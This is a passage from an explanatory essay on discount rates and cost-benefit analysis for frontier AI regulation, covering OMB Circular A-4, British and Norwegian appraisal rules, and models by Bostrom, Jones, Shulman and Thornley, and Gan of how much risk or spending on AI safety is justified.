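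r = δ̄ + η × ḡ − ½η(1 + η)σ² + ½(1 − 1/η) × V/σ²

Here δ̄ and ḡ are the consumption-weighted averages of people's pure time preferences and growth forecasts, σ is the volatility of growth, and V is the variance of people's growth forecasts. The first three terms are the Ramsey rule with a deduction for uncertainty, and the last term appears only because people disagree.

That last term can be large. Suppose η is 2, σ is 3.6%, and half the group by consumption expects growth of 1% while the other half expects 3%. The disagreement alone adds about 1.9 percentage points to the rate. One interpretation is that the two halves bet against each other on growth and both expect to win. Both then feel richer and see less need to save, which pushes the interest rate up. The term is zero when η is 1 and negative when η is below 1.

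With an η of 1, the group's discount factor is an average of individual factors, weighted by each person's wealth multiplied by their rate of pure time preference. Weitzman used equal weights instead. Jouini and colleagues contrast two sets of assumptions from British policy debates. One has a pure time preference of 1% and growth of 2.5%, which imply a discount rate of 3.5%. The other has 0.1% and 1.3%, which imply 1.4%. If each set describes half the population and both halves are equally wealthy, the impatient half gets ten-elevenths of the weight, because it spends ten times as large a share of its wealth each year. Ignoring a small correction for volatile growth, £1 million in 100 years is then worth about £50,000 today, a yearly discount rate of 3.0%. With equal weights, it would be worth about £138,000, a rate of 2.0%. An earlier paper, *How to aggregate experts discount rates* (Jouini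 and Napp, 2008), also found a higher rate than Weitzman's when people's tastes and beliefs are independent of each other.

In the very long run, the group's discount rate falls to the lowest individual rate, which may not belong to the most patient person. If η is 1 and we ignore volatility, someone with a pure time preference of 1% who expects 3% growth has a discount rate of 4%. A pessimist with a pure time preference of 2% who expects 1% growth has a rate of 3%, which the group eventually adopts. This happens even if the pessimist's forecast is badly wrong and they eventually lose nearly all their wealth on bad bets. The convergence can take hundreds of years.

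Jouini and colleagues also allow people's time preferences to reflect different views about whether the world will still exist at a given date. The people least worried about extinction then set the rate for the distant future, so the long-run rate for the flood barrier would be Chen's 1.05%, not Ana's 2.05%. That makes sense for a flood barrier, which is useful only if humanity survives, but it gives no guidance on a rule meant to make survival more likely.

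### When patience favours speed

In the running example, patience makes people more cautious about AI because its largest long-term effect is the loss of humanity's future. Patience can make people less cautious if the largest long-term effect is a benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch AI far more capable than people, counting only the welfare of those alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares launching such a system to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

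The basic model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch would let medicine hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them 1,400 years on average. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the only choice were to launch immediately or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of failure was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

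Waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The risk of failure starts at p₀ and shrinks at rate s. With a pure time preference of δ, the best delay is

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + δ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is optimal in the model. Bostrom includes only pure time preference in δ because m₀ and m₁ already account for the chance of dying.

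The next table assumes an initial risk of 50% and safety work that removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Its lower rows use a version of the formula in which a year of life after the launch is better than a year now.

| Quality of life after a successful launch | No discounting | 1% (Ana's rate) | 3% | 5% (Ben's rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 8.8 years | 11.2 years | 15.3 years | 18.6 years |
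| Twice as good | 8.5 years | 7.3 years | 5.7 years | 4.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 8.3 years | 4.7 years | 0.5 years | Launch at once |

In the top row, impatient people wait longer. Discounting at 3% shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33 and the ordinary 40 years to 18. The prize is then worth less than twice what people already have, so it justifies less risk. In the bottom row, the prize is still worth about 18 times as much as ordinary life after discounting, and impatient people are less willing to wait for it. At a 3% rate, discounting switches from lengthening the wait to shortening it when life after the launch is about one and a half times as good as life now.

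Ben would therefore be more cautious than Ana if he expected AI only to lengthen life, and less cautious if he expected it to make life much better. A survey of people's worry and patience would also have to ask what they expect from AI if it succeeds.

The best delay also depends on people's ages. Without discounting or any change in the quality of life, someone with a remaining life expectancy of 10 years would want to launch at once, while someone with 60 years left would wait almost 15 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. A temporary pause could become permanent if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group of leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades. The government in the earlier example did the opposite, repeatedly planning a pause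 and then dropping it.

In more detailed versions of the model, safety research can speed up once researchers have a finished system to study directly. The best policy in these versions is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. A limit on capability growth, like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft, would slow development instead.

### Objections to the timing model

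When the best delay is 8.8 years, the risk at launch is still 32%. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds such conclusions abhorrent and objects that the model leaves out future generations, who were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom's title and introduction state this limit, and he has told critics that counting only existing people is one part of a fuller moral view, not a position to adopt on its own.

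Haggstrom's next objection is that the model also misdescribes people alive today, because they care about more than their own healthy years. Haggstrom thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want speed for their grandparents'. But that argument doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue for its own sake.

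The recommendation to move quickly depends heavily on giving humanity's future no weight. In the example with an 8.8-year delay, life expectancy is about 774 years. Someone willing to give up only a tenth of that to make humanity's survival more likely could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to 16%.

Another objection concerns a footnote in the paper, in which the risk of failure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the model, a 50% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of half the population. Many people would refuse to kill half of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, and if Parfit was right that extinction is especially bad, the gamble is worse still. Bostrom has replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He adds that some people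 object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which would count against the certain deaths but not against the gamble. Someone might prefer the gamble for that reason, but a person who shares Parfit's view of extinction still has a strong reason to reject it.

The main results also assume that only superintelligent AI can greatly lengthen life. Bostrom finds that the best delay is longer if ordinary medicine or less powerful AI reduces deaths first. For example, if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would involve no more risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although the case for hurrying depends on that probability.

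Haggstrom also complains that the paper says nothing about consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched such a system. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A calculation of life expectancy can't show who is entitled to take the gamble on everyone's behalf. Under Haggstrom's requirement, people would vote on the policy instead of its premises, so they could refuse for reasons as different as Ben's and Chen's.

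## What government appraisal rules require

Governments already choose a probability and a discount rate whenever they compare the costs and benefits of a rule. Their official manuals mostly leave probabilities to agencies and experts. In the United States, the discount rate comes largely from the bond market.

### The American rates of 2003 and 2023

US agencies have had to estimate the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, tells them how in Circular A-4. Bolten (2003) issued the first version, *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"*, on 17 September 2003, after public comment and outside peer review.

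Under the 2003 version, agencies calculate their results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate represents the patience of consumers, which OMB estimated from thirty years of inflation-adjusted returns on ten-year government bonds. The 7% rate represents the return on private investment, which a rule may displace. If a rule has important effects on later generations, an agency may add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

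In November 2023, OMB replaced both rates with a single rate of 2% for effects over the next few decades. Most of the change came from newer data rather than a more generous attitude to the future. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) again used thirty years of returns on ten-year government bonds, but from 1993 to 2022, when interest rates were lower.

The choice of price index also affected the discount rate. The bond returns averaged 1.7% after inflation on one index, and OMB added 0.3 percentage points to match another, which gave 2%. An earlier draft had used 1.7% (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The change to 2% cuts the weight on a benefit 100 years away by about a quarter.

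OMB uses bond returns on the grounds that people can save at this rate without risk, so it measures how much later consumption they can get by giving up consumption now. But people with no savings have little influence on bond prices, while foreign investors have a good deal. Like other market rates, the bond rate reflects expected income growth as well as patience.

OMB replaced the 7% rate with a separate adjustment for investment. A dollar of lost investment may reduce later consumption by more than a dollar, so analysts can multiply the lost investment by a "shadow price" before discounting. OMB suggested testing values from 1.0 to 1.2. In its example, a rule costs $100 million in the first year and yields $50 million a year in benefits for five years. The rule's net present value is $137.6 million without the adjustment. With a shadow price of 1.2, it is $118.0 million if all the costs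 but none of the benefits affect investment.

The two methods differ far more over long periods, because the adjustment changes any cost or benefit by at most a fifth, however distant it is, whereas discounting at 7% instead of 3% divides the value of a benefit in 100 years by about 45.

### A schedule that falls after 2079

OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) set the discount rate at 2.0% for effects up to 2079, then lowered it in steps to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172. Analysts who needed rates for later years had to ask OMB.

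OMB gave two reasons for using lower discount rates in the long run. The first was ethical, that future citizens can't take part in today's decisions, so a society may not be entitled to favour itself over them the way a person may favour this year over next. The second was that future interest rates are uncertain, which makes the certainty-equivalent rate fall as the time horizon lengthens, regardless of ethics.

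OMB based the rates only on the second reason. It simulated 100,000 possible paths for interest rates, averaged the resulting discount factors and calculated the rate for each year. An agency could propose a different approach, such as one based on a view about pure time preference, but it had to consult OMB first. OMB therefore avoided the disagreement between Ana and Ben when it set the default schedule, although it acknowledged that disagreement in its discussion of ethics.

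### Back to 3% and 7%

The 2023 version of Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules for less than a year, starting on 1 March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which told OMB's director to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so by memorandum on 12 February. This is why *Guidance Is Not Enough* dates the withdrawal to January, while Febrizio and colleagues date it to February. OMB's list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 contains no later one that names Circular A-4.

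In September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency told its staff to return to discount rates of 3% and 7% in one of its air pollution tools, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that tracks changes to federal websites. EDGI reports that experts object that the law requires peer review of such guidance, and that OMB had not arranged any for its return to the 2003 text of Circular A-4. The 2003 text had already been peer reviewed, which might answer the objection, but that review was more than twenty years old. Cordes (2026), one of the eight reviewers of the 2023 draft, argues in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that newer research justified a revision, with some caveats.

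People sometimes confuse these rates with those in Circular A-94, a separate document on federal programmes. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) withdrew the circular's 2023 version on 8 April 2025 and restored the 1992 one. OMB updates some A-94 rates every year for comparisons such as whether to lease or buy a building. OMB states in this year's notice, *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026), that the updated rates do not apply to regulatory analysis.

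### Britain, Norway and the European Commission

The British Treasury's manual, the Green Book, also uses a discount rate that falls over time. In the 2022 edition, the rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125, and it eventually reaches 1% after 300 years. Norway's 2021 guidance sets 4% for the first 40 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2% after that. The European Commission recommends a constant 3% in its guidelines for impact assessments.

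The table shows what a benefit of 1,000 units of money is worth today under each set of rates, for a 2026 analysis.

| Rates | In 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2003, higher rate | 508 | 34 | 1 |
| US 2003, lower rate | 744 | 228 | 52 |
| US 2023 schedule | 820 | 372 | 154 |
| European Commission | 744 | 228 | 52 |
| United Kingdom | 709 | 197 | 51 |
| Norway | 676 | 155 | 45 |

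Britain's declining discount rate starts above the Commission's constant 3%, so the two give a benefit in 100 years almost the same weight. A declining rate therefore does not necessarily give the future more weight than a constant one.

The Green Book also contains an official catastrophe probability. Its 1.5% for time preference is made up of 0.5% for impatience and 1% for "catastrophic risk", the yearly chance that some upheaval will wipe out or radically change a policy's benefits. Over ten years, 1% a year adds up to about 9.6%, close to Ana's 10%. The two figures measure different things, since the Treasury's includes wars, natural disasters and new technology that makes a project obsolete. Still, an analyst who used the Green Book rate for a rule against AI catastrophe could count some of the danger twice.

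The Treasury has a separate discount rate for risks to life and health, starting at 1.5%. It leaves out the part of the ordinary rate that reflects rising incomes, on the grounds that a year of healthy life doesn't become less valuable to people as they get richer. That makes it better suited to extinction risk than the ordinary rate, though it still includes the 1% for catastrophic risk.

### Where the probabilities come from

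American guidance is close to the ex post approach, with the agency supplying the probabilities. In the 2023 version, OMB told agencies not to omit an effect merely because it was highly uncertain, since a rough estimate is often more accurate than implicitly treating the effect as zero. It also warned that a worst case on its own is of limited use, because it doesn't show how likely the other outcomes are.

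For rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more, OMB wanted a formal probability analysis where feasible. Agencies could fill gaps in the data by surveying experts and feeding their answers into a simulation. The 2003 version, now back in force, has the same $1 billion threshold and also allows expert judgment. Neither version specifies how to combine forecasts from experts who disagree, so an agency could get a pooled forecast of 10.1% or 1.7% from the sceptics and the concerned experts, depending on its formula.

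Sometimes an agency has no defensible probability at all. Sunstein (2014), a legal scholar who had earlier run the White House office that reviews regulations, describes catastrophic risks such as terrorist attacks and financial meltdowns for which regulators may be unable to estimate either the probability or how much a given rule would reduce it. In such a case, an agency can present several scenarios without ranking their likelihood, or it can do a *break-even analysis*, which finds the probability at which the rule's expected benefits equal its costs:

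break-even probability = cost of the rule ÷ present value of the loss it would prevent

This simple version assumes that the rule removes the whole danger. If it removed only half, the break-even probability would double.

In the running example, the rule costs 2 units and the loss would occur in ten years. The next table shows the break-even probability if an agency kept the same official rate forever.

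| Official rate | Present value of the loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (US 2003) | 7.1 | 28% |
| 3% (US 2003, European Commission) | 24.7 | 8.1% |
| 2% (US 2023, before it falls) | 40.9 | 4.9% |
| 1.5% (UK, life and health) | 57.4 | 3.5% |

The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5%, would just justify the rule against extinction at a discount rate of 2%, but not at 3%. So OMB could reverse that result by using bond data from different years. The first three rates also include an allowance for rising incomes, which does not belong in a calculation of welfare. An agency might use them anyway, because OMB told agencies in 2023 to discount all future effects, including effects on health.

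After a break-even analysis, somebody still has to judge whether the real probability is above or below the break-even figure. The analysis helps most when nearly everyone agrees on which it is. In this example, though, the sceptics' 0.12% is below every figure in the table, while the concerned group's 20% is above all but one.

Agencies can also consider the value of delaying a costly rule when they expect to learn a great deal about AI in the next few years. OMB noted in 2023 that delay can be especially damaging when the harm is irreversible. A temporary limit on AI could keep both options open, but the benefits lost during the limit count against it.

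### Whose values and whose lives

Agencies supply the probabilities, but the values come mainly from the public. Analysts measure a benefit by *willingness to pay*, the amount people would give up to get it. For risks of death, they estimate how much people will pay in total for small reductions in risk that together save one expected life, and call this amount the *value of a statistical life*.

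As the impossibility theorems imply, a government that combines experts' forecasts with citizens' values in this way will sometimes overrule a preference everyone shares.

Beliefs and values are also less separate than they appear, because people's beliefs can enter the analysis through their willingness to pay, as in Happyville. OMB recognised part of this problem in 2023. It warned that people often misjudge small changes in the chance of a rare disaster, and that their willingness to pay is hard to measure if the risk is unprecedented or mostly affects others, such as future generations. Human extinction caused by AI has all of these features.

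OMB also suggested a formula to account for people's dislike of risk, with η set to 1.4. Suppose people have a 1% chance of losing a share of their income and a 99% chance of losing nothing, and a rule would remove that risk.

| Share of income at risk | Expected loss | Certain loss that is equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 12.1% |

For any probability above zero, the right-hand column rises towards 100% as the share at risk approaches everything a person has. The formula is reasonable for a recession, but if an agency treated extinction as a complete loss of income, the formula would justify almost any sacrifice to remove even a tiny risk. The agency would therefore need another way to value survival.

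A milder version of the idea is more useful. OMB pointed out that a rule is worth more if it helps most when other things are going badly, because people value extra help more when they have less. It suggested that pandemic preparedness spending might have this added value, and said that accounting for it would be like using a lower discount rate. The same reasoning would apply to protection against an AI disaster that left survivors poorer.

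Whose lives an agency counts may matter more than the discount rate it uses. Under the 2003 text, agencies focus on citizens and residents of the United States and report effects abroad separately. Febrizio and colleagues explain that the 2023 version also allowed agencies to count effects on some noncitizens living abroad. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, so if an agency valued every life equally, counting the whole world would multiply the benefit of preventing human extinction by about 24 and divide the break-even probability by the same number.

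US agencies by standard practice use the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor people. The guidance on later generations is vaguer. In 2023, OMB referred to future citizens and residents affected by today's choices. This plainly includes people who will live near stored nuclear waste, but it is less clear whether it includes people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

### Assessments of actual AI rules

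The official assessments of several prominent AI rules do not quantify the risk of catastrophe. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act concentrated on uses it classed as high-risk, such as software for hiring. It estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, but it gave no probability of a catastrophe and no value for preventing one. The assessment didn't cover the law's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models because negotiators added them later.

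In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of very large AI models to report regularly on their training runs and safety tests. The department estimated that the paperwork would take about 5,000 hours a year across all companies, but it did not estimate how much the reports would reduce the risk of a disaster. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

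California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The legislature's fiscal analysis covered the cost to the state but did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe or the value of avoiding one.

Reporting rules are hard to assess because a report makes nobody safer unless someone acts on it. An analyst would need to estimate the probability of catastrophe, the chance that a report reveals the danger in time, and the chance that a company or government then responds well. If these were 5%, 20% and 50%, the rule would reduce the risk by half a percentage point. Leaving out the benefit is easier to defend in public than any of those guesses, but it gives readers a precise cost with no estimate of the benefit to compare it with.

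### Who would decide under the bills in Congress

If one of the AI bills before Congress becomes law, the Commerce Department will probably have to write regulations to carry it out. Circular A-4 would set the discount rates for assessing major regulations, currently 3% and 7%, unless Congress chooses otherwise. But the circular covers regulations that apply generally. An official deciding whether to block a particular model would not ordinarily have to produce such an assessment, and would have more freedom to choose a probability and a discount rate.

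The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it weighs a model's benefits against its risks. Licensed assessors would make the estimates that decide a case, within limits that the Under Secretary of Commerce sets. Congress would have no say in those estimates unless it wrote them into the law.

The bill's damage threshold for catastrophic events also contains a value judgment. It treats more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as comparable to more than $1 billion of property damage. This works out to about $20 million per victim, the same order of magnitude as the values US agencies use for a statistical life. But an accident that kills 60 people and an event that kills everyone would both pass the threshold, so any duty that depends only on passing it would apply equally to each.

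The SAFE AI Act draft would give more discretion to officials. To set bounds on the growth of capabilities, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to judge how much danger each increase in speed adds. The sponsors' emergency power applies to models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and requiring immediacy can work like a high discount rate. A model that is likely to cause harm next month would clearly qualify, while one that makes a disaster in 2050 slightly more likely might not, even if its expected harm is far greater.

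Some members of Congress would go further and require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Under such a law, the burden of proof may matter as much as the official estimate. Suppose a regulator finds it plausible that the probability of catastrophe is anywhere between Chen's 0.5% and Ana's 10%, and would accept a release if the probability is below 2.2%. If the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, the regulator refuses the release because the probability might be above 2.2%. If the regulator has to show that the model is too dangerous, the release goes ahead because the probability might be below 2.2%. The evidence and the acceptable risk are the same in both cases, so Congress would in effect choose between Ana's estimate and Chen's when it assigned the burden of proof.

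## What a cost-benefit analysis of a frontier AI rule shows

Official assessments of AI rules mostly leave out the value of preventing a catastrophe. Several economists and philosophers have tried to estimate it. Their estimates depend on the discount rate, but usually much more on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they expect a policy to reduce the danger.

### How much to spend on safety

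In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of national income should go to reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. He starts from the 2020 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

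Jones's formula for the best level of spending has three factors:

share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by a year's consumption. This ratio is about 180 for an average American. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

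In the full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The baseline case assumes a 1% chance that the danger strikes, once, in ten years if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The yearly discount factor is 0.99, and the analysis counts only people now alive. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

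| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

If the risk is only 0.1%, the best spending is zero, because even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys.

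Jones also ran 10 million simulations with uncertain inputs, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65%. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with zero spending fell to 13%. Choosing the range of risks requires a belief about how dangerous AI is, so the analyst settles much of the dispute before running the simulation.

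### A mismatch in the units

The 15.8% looks too high given the model's inputs. Spending that share for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. After discounting, and allowing for people being ten years older by then, Jones values a remaining life at about 122 years of consumption. The fall in risk is therefore worth about 0.4 years of consumption, a quarter of what it costs.

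The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 draft measures spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years. Measuring both in ten-year periods divides the value of life by ten, which has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The next table applies both versions of the calculation to several probabilities from earlier sections, treating each as a risk over the next ten years.

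| Ten-year risk | Jones's formula | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% (Chen) | 8% | 0 |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 16% | 0 |
| 5% (AI researchers) | 33% | 8% |
| 10% (Ana) | 40% | 16% |
| 20% (concerned group) | 46% | 23% |

When the units match, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%, or about 0.8% if the analysis also counts one future generation. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Jones said that even a 1% probability would justify "economically large and meaningful" action. That could still be true if safety spending works better than the baseline assumes. At a 1% risk, some spending would be worthwhile if spending a year's GDP could remove more than about 80% of the removable risk.

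In both columns, a government that believed the sceptics would spend nothing, and one that believed the concerned group would spend more than a fifth of GDP. Discounting matters much less here than the choice of whom to believe. The two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 167, while raising the discount rate from 1% to 7% would cut the benefit by a little under half, because Jones takes the value of a life as given and discounts it over only ten years.

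### What present lives alone can justify

Shulman and Thornley use the ordinary cost-benefit methods of US agencies to argue for preventing catastrophes. They consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

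Each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and their share, $517 billion, is still more than the cost.

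These numbers are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley themselves estimate that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The larger reduction in risk multiplies the benefit by five, while the lower discount rate multiplies it by only about 1.5.

Even with the cautious values, the programme needs to reduce the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points to break even. Shulman and Thornley start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that imply a total risk of about 1.85% a decade, so the programme would need to prevent only a small part of it. A sceptic might put the risk from AI at 0.12% by 2100, which is less than 0.02 points a decade. For that person, the programme would have to prevent wars and pandemics to break even.

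But most of the money would go to those other dangers. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. To break even on the same cautious values, that part would have to reduce the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the AI risk that the sceptic sees. Safety research could therefore be worth funding on almost anyone's estimate. A limit on AI development is much harder to justify to the sceptic, because it could cost far more than $10 billion.

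Shulman and Thornley are also far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would reduce it by about 0.005 points, a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume. This difference matters as much as the differences between many people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but surveys of experts rarely cover it.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

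A rule that slows AI also gives up some of AI's benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) considers a gamble that either kills everyone at once or permanently raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The next table shows the largest extinction risk at which the gamble is worth taking. As in the Ramsey rule, η measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

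| η | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. With an η of 2, unlimited wealth therefore justifies only a slightly larger gamble than rapid growth does. Longer life isn't subject to this limit because it adds years instead of making the existing ones richer. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200.

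Two people who both put the extinction risk at 5% could disagree about the gamble if one had an η of 1 and the other an η of 3. They could also disagree if both had an η of 2 but only one expected AI to cure the diseases of old age.

The effect of patience depends on the kind of benefit. With an η of 2 and infinite consumption as the prize, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, since there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. (Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence also sometimes favours speed when people are patient.)

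Jones points out that people in poor countries gain more from an extra dollar and might accept more risk for it. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. The companies' willingness to go ahead is therefore poor evidence that the risk is acceptable to everyone else.

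The calculations leave out safety research, which might make waiting worthwhile even for someone who would accept the gamble today. Like Bostrom's model, they treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that rejecting this assumption could lower the acceptable risk.

### Break-even probabilities for the running example

In the running example, the rule's break-even probability depends on how much of the future counts. The next table compares the endless future assumed so far with a shorter horizon that includes only the first 40 years of the loss, from year 10 to year 50.

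| Discount rate | Endless future | Years 10 to 50 only |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 28% | 30% |
| 5% | 16.5% | 19% |
| 3% | 8.1% | 11.6% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| 0% | Any above zero | 5.0% |

Leaving out the years after 2076 triples the break-even probability at a 1% discount rate but makes little difference at 7%, because the higher rate has already removed most of those years' value. A low discount rate therefore lowers the break-even probability most when the analysis also counts the distant future.

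If only the 40 years count, beliefs about the risk matter much more than the discount rate, which changes the decision only for people who put the risk between 5% and 30%. Ana, at 10%, would accept the rule at a discount rate of 2% and reject it at 3%. Chen, at 0.5%, would reject it even without discounting, since the expected benefit would be only 0.2 units. With an endless future, Chen would accept it at any rate below about 0.24%, and anyone who puts the risk above zero would accept it if the rate were close enough to zero.

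Discounting also matters more when the danger is further away. If the same endless loss began in 40 years instead of ten, the break-even probability at a 1% discount rate would rise only from 2.2% to 3%. At 7%, the loss would be worth less than 1 unit today, so the rule would fail the cost-benefit test even if the catastrophe were certain.

These figures also assume that the full danger would remain without the rule. Companies might slow down voluntarily, and the rule would then reduce the danger by less. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that lose all future profits if a disaster happens. The firms are more likely to hold back if they discount the future less or face a greater hazard. An analyst who thinks companies are patient and worried should therefore expect a rule to achieve less.

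### Promising safety and speed together

Gan found that a regulator may be unable to promise both to cap the monthly risk and to limit delays to one year, because nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan also describes a plan that meets both limits if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply.

Under this plan, a company uses all its computing power for safety research for the first year. It then follows its original path of development, one year behind schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so following that path takes an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half. The company uses the rest for safety research until development is complete.

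If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. In the first two years they lose all of it, because no computing power is left to serve them until month 30.

The 75% is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan sets the model's level of danger to match it, so the model provides no evidence that the true figure is 75%. If an analyst assumed a 5% risk at full speed and scaled the danger down in proportion, the same plan would reduce the risk to about 0.3%, and customers would still lose 13% of five-year services. With the sceptics' 0.12% as the starting risk, customers would lose the same share of services for a reduction of about a tenth of a percentage point. Gan doesn't convert lives and lost services into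 a common unit, so the comparison doesn't show which of these trades is worth making.

Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce what customers lose when the company keeps both promises. If the regulator knew that safety research was at least as productive as the AI Futures Project assumes, the company could keep both promises after 7.5 months of safety work. Customers would lose 4.1% of services over five years, and the risk would again be 8%.

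A company can stay within Gan's monthly ceiling and still be likely to cause a catastrophe. The ceiling allows about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe each month, which compounds to 77% over 30 months. Slowing development can also increase the risk. In a version of the model where safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for developing stronger models raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating each dangerous model. People who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether slowing development reduces it.

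### Whether anyone can price such a disaster

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the inputs are too poor for any of this arithmetic to be useful. They describe the numbers as speculation laundered through "pseudo-quantification". They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk might come too late, but add that governments have to set priorities and are right not to prepare for alien invasions.

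*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends explicit probabilities as a way to hold forecasters to account. People can check who has been right about AI progress and use probabilities alongside scenario planning. This defence works better for forecasts of the next few years than for forecasts of extinction.

Past disasters don't supply the missing numbers either. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, considers extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused. This would probably give a very low extinction risk, but for today's technology rather than the future systems that people fear.

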